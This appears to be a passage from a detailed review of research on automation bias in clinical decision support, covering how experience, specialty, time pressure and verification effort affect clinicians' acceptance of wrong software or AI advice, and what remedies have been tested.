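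Knowledge also determines whether a resident can recognise bad advice. On a scale from one to five, the advanced residents typically rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at one and the early residents at three. To see that a low estimate must be wrong, a resident has to be able to tell from the report that the lump is probably malignant.

The advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, but their task was easier. The reports described the findings in words, so the residents did not have to interpret an image. The misleading estimates also differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points. Smaller errors might have misled the advanced residents too.

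In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians, about half of them still in training, each review the records of four children and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Without the software, trainees were right 65% of the time and fully trained clinicians 68%, so the two groups seem to have been about equally skilled. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time.

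This would be the best evidence that trainees trust software more if it rested on more decisions, but the percentages represent none of four and four of six. The wrong suggestions also concerned only two children. The researchers had accidentally left in one child's notes a sentence stating that the child had autism, and the software's suggestion contradicted it. Four of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion got this case wrong, but three of the six who worked without it also did, evidently because they overlooked the sentence.

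Years of practice are a crude measure of skill. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, mid-career physicians edited more electrocardiogram reports than their junior or most senior colleagues.

### Do some specialties resist wrong advice better?

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short case description, with correct advice for six patients and wrong advice for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist.

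| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy with wrong advice, compared with right advice | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Wrong in both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right in both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The second and third rows suggest that radiologists resist wrong advice better, but the first row does not. The last two rows imply that, when the advice was wrong, radiologists correctly diagnosed about 50% of cases and the other physicians about 38%. Adding the drops in the first row to these figures gives about 90% and 75% with right advice. Radiologists were more accurate with either kind of advice, and both groups made roughly half as many correct diagnoses with wrong advice as with right advice. Since nobody worked without advice, part of that difference came from losing helpful advice, not from being harmed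 by wrong advice.

Radiologists recognised bad advice more readily than the other physicians. They rated wrong advice one point lower in quality than right advice, compared with 0.4 points among the other physicians. They also rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but labelling it as AI advice did not significantly change their diagnoses. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice within either group.

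A follow-up suggests that much of the gap between the specialties came from radiologists knowing better where to look. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice and sometimes marked the relevant area on the X-ray. With the marks, internal and emergency physicians did about as well as radiologists. The study did not test whether they would have been as good as radiologists at rejecting a mark in the wrong place.

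In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) combined experiments in six diagnostic settings, involving more than 300 professionals. The settings were knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three kinds of endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one.

When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. The paper's two sets of pooled results differ slightly, but both imply that clinicians gave up about one in six correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they corrected only about one diagnosis in three. Clinicians therefore failed more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although answering first may have made them more attached to their own diagnosis.

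Cabitza and colleagues use a measure of automation bias that is zero when clinicians give up as many right answers as they keep, so a negative value only means that clinicians kept more than half. Cabitza and colleagues call the bias negligible because the value was negative in every setting, but losing one right answer in six is a substantial effect and still gives a negative value.

This measure is useful for comparing specialties because it mainly reflects cases where the clinician was right at first, so skill affects it less. The six settings had broadly similar values, with overlapping confidence intervals, although a separate analysis in the paper found more variation than chance would explain. The settings differed much more in how often clinicians gave way to any contrary advice, from 13% of disagreements for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays.

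Neither study directly tested whether specialties differ once skill is held constant, and neither shows that they do. In the six settings, each specialty had its own cases and its own AI, so a difference could come from the specialty, the cases or the AI. A proper test would give clinicians from two specialties the same cases without advice, select the cases that members of both got right with similar confidence, and then show everyone the same wrong suggestions for those cases.

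### How much work it takes to check the advice

The difficulty of a task is separate from the difficulty of checking advice about it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research with this distinction in mind. Verification complexity is the amount of work it takes to find out whether the software is right. A doctor can check a warning about two drugs by looking up one entry in a handbook. A radiologist checking a suggested grade for a mammogram has to do the whole task of reading it, so the software saves effort only if the radiologist doesn't check thoroughly.

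Human factors researchers had mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, such as flying a plane while monitoring its instruments. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, usually diagnoses in which the advice was hard to check. They suggest that automation bias depends on the mental effort a decision requires, whether or not the person is also doing something else. However, they drew this conclusion by comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and few of those studies tested whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

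When an AI marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check that spot, but when it marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image to find a cancer it missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at these cancers.

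In Gaube's 2021 experiment, the same physicians read all eight X-rays. Wrong advice had a particularly large effect on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. To reject the advice, a physician had to know to look there. Another X-ray was difficult whether the advice was right or wrong. Wrong advice therefore does not necessarily do the most damage on hard cases, though eight X-rays are too few to establish a pattern.

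In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, neither longer lists of drugs nor interruptions increased automation bias. This need not contradict the review, because the experiment varied the amount of work and left verification complexity much the same. A longer list doesn't make any single drug harder to check, since each still has one handbook entry.

Most students in the experiment did not look up the dangerous drug when no alert appeared, which shows that making advice easy to check is not enough. Researchers could test the effect of verification complexity on its own by keeping the prescribing task the same and varying how many sources a student must consult to discover that an alert is wrong.

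Uncertain cases may be especially risky because there is no single fact to look up. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure.

### Pathologists against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on a task that is quick to do but slow to check. Before some genetic tests of a tumour, a pathologist estimates by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. Counting them would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work.

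The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate for about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Both times, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. That threshold is the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing.

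Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 moved from the right side of the line to the wrong side in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report this as a 7% rate of automation bias. They note that it matches the 6% to 11% found in earlier research, but the match means little because a rate based on all answers depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

Only 29 estimates moved to the right side of the cutoff for sequencing after correct advice. The AI reduced the average error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12, but the switches across the cutoff produced nine more errors than corrections in judging whether a sample was suitable. Some of the 67 switches might have happened without the AI. A pathologist who looks at the same image two weeks later can easily estimate 27% instead of 23%, and the experiment didn't include a second reading without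 AI to measure how often this happens.

When the AI's estimate fell on the other side of the threshold, pathologists usually stayed on their original side, whether or not the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to accept contrary advice. But the pathologists still moved their estimates a good deal towards the AI's. In a statistical model, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the pathologist's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. If a pathologist first said 40% and the AI's estimate was 20%, the final answer would be around 31%. That shift doesn't count as automation bias because it doesn't cross the threshold. The weight on the first estimate also doesn't prove that pathologists clung to it, since a person who judges the same image twice will tend to reach a similar answer.

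Time pressure made no difference to the number of answers changed from right to wrong, which was 19 in both the timed and untimed conditions. It did increase reliance on the AI slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The wrong answers also seemed worse under time pressure, missing the truth by 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases this could be due to chance. A ten-second countdown also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a long day with too many samples very well.

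More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The model predicts that someone with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than someone with less than five, though only two participants were that junior. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because its agreement reassured them. These results cover reliance on good and bad advice together, so they don't show that experience prevented errors, since a pathologist who ignores the AI also misses its corrections.

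### The evidence on each factor

The counts below cover only the studies discussed here, and the literature contains others.

| Factor | Direction of effect | Studies | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experience or training | More wrong final answers after wrong advice | 4, of which 3 found it | Moderate for the errors, weak for greater trust as their cause |
| Less experience | More reliance on advice, good or bad | 2 | Fairly weak: 54 participants in total |
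| Less experience | No clear effect on changes from right to wrong | 1 | Weak: only 27 such changes |
| Greater skill at the task | Larger losses on difficult cancers | 1 | Weak: six readers |
| Specialty | No clear difference once skill is considered | 2 | Weak: no direct test at equal skill |
| Advice that is hard to check | More automation bias | 1 review, 2 experiments | Fairly weak: mostly indirect comparisons |
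| Longer list of drugs | No measurable effect | 1 | Weak: the longer lists were barely harder |
| Interruptions | No measurable effect | 1 | Fairly weak: students in a simulation |
| Time pressure | Slightly more reliance, but no more changes from right to wrong | 1 | Weak: 19 changes in each condition |
| Confidence in one's unaided answer | Slightly less reliance | 1 | Weak: borderline statistical significance |

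## Does decision support help on balance?

Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice show how much harm the software can do when it fails. Whether a hospital is better off with the software also depends on how often it is right and how much it helps when it is.

### The cost of wrong advice

The best-known estimate of the effect of wrong advice comes from the systematic review in Goddard's thesis. Goddard screened 13,821 records, found 74 studies of automation bias in medicine, aviation and other fields, and reported that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

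That figure comes from only four of the 74 studies. Three are the electrocardiogram experiments by Hillson, Tsai and Southern. In the fourth, by Sowan in 2006, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

| Study | Wrong answers with the computer | Wrong answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
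| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

The 26% is a relative increase. In absolute terms, clinicians gave about 12 more wrong answers per 100 when the computer was wrong.

The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 11% to 44%, but it is probably too narrow because it treats every answer as independent. Tsai's 360 answers came from 30 residents, and Southern's 105 residents each seem to have been counted twice, once for their reading of the tracing and once for the treatment they recommended.

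Sowan's study also gave nurses no advice. It compared two ways of presenting an order, so the pooled figure is mainly an estimate for electrocardiogram printouts. Drug alerts may mislead people more than those printouts do. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, a missing alert increased by 58% the rate at which students prescribed the dangerous drug, and a false alert made them almost nine times as likely to drop a safe drug.

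### Trials of decision support in practice

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 studies in which clinicians treated real patients with or without decision support. The studies covered 1.2 million patients and tested reminders, alerts and similar prompts, but not specialised diagnostic software.

Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). For prescribing alone, the gain was 4.4 points. In the typical control group, 39% of patients received the recommended care, so even with decision support more than half did not receive that care.

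This measure is poorly suited to detecting automation bias. It counts following the software's recommendations as an improvement, so a doctor's decision to follow a recommendation that was wrong for a particular patient would usually count as a success. It also leaves out dangers that the software was not designed to flag.

Patients' health is a better test, because it reflects both the errors that software prevents and those it causes. Thirty of the trials reported outcomes such as controlled blood pressure, bleeding or death, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. The improvement may have been small because many recommended actions have only a weak or delayed effect on health, and because clinicians ignore many prompts. Automation bias could also have cancelled out some of the benefit, but the other explanations are simpler.

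The results varied far more than chance would explain. A quarter of the trials found gains of at least 10 points, and one found a gain of 62. Gains were larger in pediatrics and where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues conclude that finding a system that works well is still largely trial and error.

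Antibiotic prescribing may be one of the more promising uses of decision support. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* pooled seven studies and found that the odds of death were 24% lower with it. The confidence interval just includes no effect, and results varied considerably between studies.

### Newer systems

There is less evidence on artificial intelligence. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) found only five randomised trials, four of them in radiology. It reports an average improvement in diagnostic accuracy of 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and no longer statistically significant if one trial is left out. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its four trials of deep learning average 0.38, and the fifth, with 58 physicians, found 0.02. For the overall average to be 0.18, that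 small trial would need more weight than the other four combined.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. At that effect size, an average physician using a model would do better than about 58% of physicians without one. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter criteria and could pool only two studies for most outcomes. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by about five percentage points, but the predicted range for a new setting, from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, is too wide to be of any use to a hospital.

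Access to a model doesn't always help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes two randomised trials of GPT-4. In one, with 50 physicians, diagnostic reasoning scores were barely higher with GPT-4 than without it (76% against 74%). In the other, with 92 physicians, scores on treatment decisions were 6.5 points higher with GPT-4, but each case took about two minutes longer.

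All of these physicians worked on written or simulated cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers used electronic records with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but this could be due to chance. An independent review found no sign that the model had harmed patients. However, the trial had fewer than 200 treatment failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

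### How accurate does the software need to be?

Average results apply to software with a particular error rate. To estimate what would happen with better or worse software, suppose that correct advice improves results by *g* per case and wrong advice worsens them by *c*. If the software is right in a proportion *a* of cases, it helps on balance when

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *c*, or equivalently *a* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

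The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It depends on how people respond to the advice as well as on the software.

Goddard's general practitioners received correct advice 364 times and wrong advice 156 times. If all 68 improvements followed correct advice, *g* is 68/364, or 18.7%. If all 27 negative consultations followed wrong advice, *c* is 27/156, or 17.3%. The break-even accuracy, *c*/(*g* + *c*), is then 17.3/36.0, or about 48%. The simulator was right 70% of the time, so it helped on balance.

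If some GPs corrected themselves after wrong advice, or switched from a right answer to a wrong one after correct advice, the true break-even accuracy is lower than 48%. The counts are also small enough that chance alone could put it anywhere from about 38% to 58%.

The 48% figure is close to the GPs' unaided accuracy of 50% because people who cannot tell good advice from bad, and change their answers equally often for both, benefit from any system that is more accurate than they are. A specialist who is right 90% of the time but no better at judging advice would benefit only from software that is right more than 90% of the time.

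Lyell's experiment gives a higher break-even figure. Per 100 scenarios, working software prevented about 41 dangerous prescriptions and two wrongly dropped drugs, so *g* is 43. Faulty software caused about 29 extra dangerous prescriptions and 57 extra dropped drugs, so *c* is 86. If both kinds of error matter equally, the software breaks even when it works properly in 67% of scenarios.

Prescribing errors are rarely equally serious. Missing a lethal interaction is much worse than leaving out a laxative, and leaving out an anticoagulant can be worse than prescribing a drug that causes a rash.

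| Weight of a dangerous prescription, compared with a dropped safe drug | *g* | *c* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 43 | 86 | 67% |
| Ten times as much | 410 | 344 | 46% |
| One-tenth as much | 6 | 60 | 91% |

The software looks better if lethal interactions are given more weight, because working alerts prevented 41 dangerous prescriptions and missing alerts added only 29. Most of the errors caused by faulty software came from false alerts, which led students to drop drugs that patients needed.

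These figures leave out the students' other mistakes, such as copying an order wrongly. Students made fewer of those whenever the software was running, even when its alerts were faulty. Counting every error equally lowers the break-even accuracy from 67% to roughly 55%.

These percentages cannot be compared directly with the accuracy of software on a ward, because all of Lyell's scenarios contained a dangerous drug and most real orders are safe. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, the software was right about 90% of them, missed 10 dangerous orders and raised 990 false alerts. If prescribers responded as Lyell's students did, the software would reduce dangerous prescriptions from about 49 to 15. But the false alerts would make them drop about 560 safe drugs, or about 17 for every dangerous prescription prevented. The software would do more good than harm only if a dangerous prescription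 was more than about 17 times as bad as a dropped safe drug.

Practising clinicians override most alerts, so both numbers would be smaller. The example shows that software can be right about nine orders in ten and still do more harm than good if people believe its false alerts.

### What the average hides

Two systems with the same average benefit can harm very different numbers of people. In McKibbon's study of 23 clinicians searching for answers, the number of right answers rose only from 18 to 19 out of 46. According to Goddard's review, 11% of the answers, or five, went from right to wrong, so six must have gone from wrong to right to produce the net gain of one.

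Averages also hide differences between clinicians. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, although the model outperformed most of them. Rajpurkar warned that giving everyone the same assistance could help some physicians and harm others. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and it did harm when the model was uncertain.

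*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from AI and the most to lose. It cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most, alongside Dratsch's mammography experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists gave the most wrong answers after wrong advice.

Software also changes which patients are harmed. Doctors have different gaps in their knowledge, so without software their mistakes are spread over many kinds of patient. When they use it, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among the patients it handles badly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a normally reliable system that is used on a kind of case missing from its training data. The system may report a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.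 If such cases are rare, average accuracy will hardly change, even if nearly all of these patients are misdiagnosed.

Shared mistakes are also harder for colleagues to catch. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 20% of dangerous orders, for unrelated reasons. Together they let through 4%. Now suppose both rely on the same drug database, and each misses only 10%. If they miss the same orders, 10% now reach the patient. An experiment that tested only doctors would show this as an improvement.

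The errors that software causes may also be more serious than those it prevents. Lyell's experiment couldn't test this, because the same dangerous drugs appeared with and without alerts. Hospital software detects some dangers more reliably than others. In hospitals using the Medi-Span drug database, for example, it caught nearly all allergy dangers but missed most drugs that were unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis. If the missed dangers are more serious, a count of errors will make the software look safer than it is.

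### Is it reasonable to follow a more accurate system?

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be good judgement. A doctor who is right half the time, and knows that a system is right 70% of the time, will make fewer mistakes by following it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that someone who always follows a system is exactly as accurate as the system. Goddard's GPs would have done better if they had always followed theirs.

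| What the GPs could have done | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Ignored the advice | 50% |
| What they actually did | 58% |
| Copied every recommendation | 70% |
| Followed all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice | About 85% |

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, an AI system working alone scored 90%. Clinicians scored 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI went first, and 75% with ordinary references. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. On this reading, the main problem is that clinicians reject too much good advice.

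The harm, however, includes answers that clinicians had right before they saw the advice. The GPs in Goddard's study gave up 27 right prescriptions, and would have given up about 79 if they had copied every recommendation. They would have gained more right answers than they lost, but those gains would not have helped the patients whose doctor had already chosen the right drug.

Researchers therefore distinguish between how often people follow advice and how well they choose when to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separate measures for following advice at the wrong rate and for choosing badly when to follow it. On a rough version of that split, Goddard's GPs lost about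 12 percentage points by not always following the simulator, and following it every time would still have left them 15 points short of the best possible score.

The reply has limits too, because some of the 27 right answers were probably guesses. A GP who is barely more than half sure has good reason to follow a system that is right 70% of the time, and that decision is sensible even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

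The argument for deference is weaker outside the experiment, because clinicians seldom know how accurate their software is for the patient in front of them. The same record system and drug database can miss far more dangers at one hospital than at another. The argument also applies only when the clinician has no better way to decide. Goddard's GPs had no drug reference, so they had to choose between their own judgement and the simulator's advice. Lyell's students had a reliable handbook, but they seldom used it to check the dangerous drug when the software raised no alert.

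## What reduces wrong acceptance?

A remedy for automation bias has to make clinicians reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. General scepticism is not enough because it reduces acceptance of both. The remedies in earlier sections offer little help. Heatmaps recovered only a small part of the accuracy clinicians lost when using a biased model, the evidence for showing several diagnoses is weak, and tiered alerts are meant to make prescribers heed true warnings, not question false ones.

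### Telling doctors how far to trust the model

After finding that trained physicians accepted planted errors, Ihsan Qazi's group in Lahore designed a trial of a "nudge", a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. Under the plan in the registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, about 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training in language models diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contain deliberate, clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen group also sees the nudge, which states the model's baseline accuracy and uses a colour to show how much confidence to place in each recommendation.

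The entry gives no results, so it can't show whether the nudge worked or what drawbacks it had. But the nudge's two parts should have different effects. The accuracy statement is the same for every case, so it can't help a doctor pick out the wrong recommendations. Suppose it lowers doctors' acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations from 80% to 60%. In 100 cases like the trial's, half of them with errors, doctors would reject ten more wrong recommendations and ten more right ones. If the model were right 90% of the time, they would reject two more wrong ones and 18 more right ones. They would reach some of those 18 answers on their own, but the trade-off is still much worse than the trial would suggest. A high accuracy figure could also increase trust in wrong advice.

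The colours could help doctors tell good advice from bad, but only if the warning colours appear on the bad advice. If the researchers gave a warning colour to the recommendations they had altered, the trial would test whether doctors heed an accurate warning, but a real model can assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation. The confidence chart in the pill-checking experiment made pharmacists more cautious about all bottles, including those filled correctly.

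### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also hide advice that is likely to be wrong, an approach computer scientists call selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefit by assuming that clinicians who get no advice decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

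As in Jabbour's earlier trial, the patients had acute respiratory failure and could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of these, or none. Clinicians chose whether to give the standard treatment for each condition. They handled three cases alone and then six with AI. Three of the AI cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One randomly assigned group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the marked predictions with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed its predictions for the other conditions.

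The table covers only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, to about 50%, and withholding those predictions recovered about five points. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in untreated conditions was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

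The last two rows show that withholding wrong predictions did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians left about as many conditions untreated when the model deferred as when it wrongly rated the disease as unlikely. Withholding did help when the model would have wrongly rated a disease as likely, removing almost all of the unnecessary treatment those predictions had caused.

Clinicians may therefore have read the message as a weak "no", reasoning that the model would have flagged pneumonia if it had rated it likely. They had ticked a box confirming that a deferral expressed no opinion, but people can understand a rule and still not apply it. The other predictions on the screen may also have influenced them. If the model rates heart failure as likely, the clinician has a reason for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia. Asking for an explicit answer doesn't seem to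 be enough to prevent this, because the form already required a likelihood for each of the three diseases.

Reassurance alone doesn't explain why clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred than when they worked alone. Reassured clinicians might be expected to find them easier. Hiding all three predictions for a patient would help separate the explanations, because no other diagnosis would then stand out.

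When the model deferred, clinicians who had used decision support before left two percentage points more conditions untreated, compared with 13 points for first-time users. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

The filter was also more accurate than any a hospital could buy, because it used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right. Software in real use has to filter predictions by their estimated uncertainty, so it would still show wrong predictions that had low uncertainty.

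### Deciding before seeing the advice

If clinicians commit to an answer before the software shows its own, they have to examine the case, and the advice can't shape what they look for. But they may then defend their first answer against good advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two sequences with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings first and could then revise them. The table uses the findings radiologists were most likely to agree on, where the right answers are most reliable.

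| Accuracy | AI shown from the start | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's output seems to have made radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right, though with so few participants either difference could be due to chance. If the measured differences are accurate, then by the break-even formula from the last section, it is better to show the AI's output from the start when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time across all findings, and radiologists who saw its output from the start were slightly more accurate overall (91% against 90%).

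The radiologists who decided first rarely used the AI's advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The published accuracy and agreement rates imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. For these radiologists, deciding first mostly replaced the risk of over-reliance with neglect of good advice. They also rated the AI as less useful. In the six-setting study by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians also answered first and similarly neglected good advice.

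*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a language model that set out where it agreed and disagreed with doctors and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors in this trial were more willing to change their minds. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. But doctors who saw the analysis first still scored 8.9 percentage points higher on those decisions than doctors who answered first. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial measured how much deciding first lowers scores much better than how well it protects against accepting wrong advice.

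Having the doctor go first seems to add only a modest amount of time. Radiologists in Fogliato's study averaged just over three minutes per X-ray in either order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took 57 seconds longer when the doctor went first (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half is small for a difficult diagnosis but would be unworkable for every routine prescription.

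Deciding first also does not protect against a missing alert. In electronic prescribing, the doctor already enters the order before the software checks it. Lyell's students chose each drug before any alert could appear, but they looked up fewer of the dangerous drugs because they expected the software to warn them. An early answer is independent only if the clinician has done the checks the software is supposed to do.

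### Putting the evidence beside the alert

Showing the relevant fact next to the advice should make verification quicker and therefore more common. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues concluded that the interventions tested so far, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little. By then, two studies had tested this kind of display in prescribing, though neither was designed to study automation bias.

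In *Reducing prescribing errors through creatinine clearance alert redesign* (Melton, Zillich and colleagues, 2015), 20 prescribers at a US veterans' clinic treated invented patients with poor kidney function. Each prescriber used the existing alerts in one session and redesigned ones in another, at least two weeks apart. Three drugs needed a lower dose or had to be stopped. The old alert gave a general warning before the prescriber had chosen a drug. The new one appeared after the order, described the risk, showed the results in a table and linked to more laboratory values.

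Prescribers made errors in 47 of 60 decisions with the old design and 26 of 60 with the new one. The links to laboratory values probably contributed little to this improvement. Prescribers opened the results more often with the new design, but seven of the 11 who opened them while ordering spironolactone, a diuretic that raises potassium, still prescribed it even though the patient's potassium was already too high. The better timing and clearer warning may have helped more. The study shows how to get prescribers to accept good advice, but because all of the alerts were correct, it didn't test how to help them reject bad advice.

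Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) describes a larger trial that put laboratory values in the alert. In it, 1,029 outpatient physicians received alerts about drug combinations that can raise potassium dangerously. A randomly chosen group also saw the patient's latest potassium level or kidney test result. When potassium was already high, these physicians were not significantly more likely than the others to heed the alert. Among the ten patients with the highest levels who received the drugs anyway, four developed dangerously high potassium, and two of them needed hospital treatment. The trial didn't record whether physicians had ordered extra blood tests as a precaution.

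The result is more encouraging for patients with normal values, whose alerts physicians followed 14.6% of the time when they could see the values and 18.6% when they could not. Many of these alerts were probably unnecessary, so seeing the values may have helped physicians dismiss them with good reason. This is the closest either study comes to showing that easier verification reduces commission errors, but nobody judged which alerts were false.

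Showing a source passage has a similar limit. The dermatology physicians who used CORA resisted most wrong answers when its sources didn't seem to support them, but only about a third when a source seemed to. Evidence attached to an alert also can't help when no alert appears. To prevent omission errors, the software would have to show the relevant facts beside every order, which would give prescribers far more to read. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi therefore ask designers to make verification easier without increasing workload.

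US regulation also relies on clinicians checking the software's advice. The FDA's non-binding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that software intended to be exempt from device rules explain the basis of its advice in plain language and flag missing or unexpected patient data, so that clinicians can review the advice independently and not rely primarily on it. The guidance treats automation bias as a risk, but it calls for testing only "in some cases" to check whether users can carry out this review.

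### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors who reject the software's advice may also worry about how a jury would see that decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The main experiment appeared in NEJM AI in May 2025. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells such software, gives the comparison figures for the experiment's 1,334 participants.

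| Participants who sided against the radiologist | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each column, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the figure for the brain bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%.

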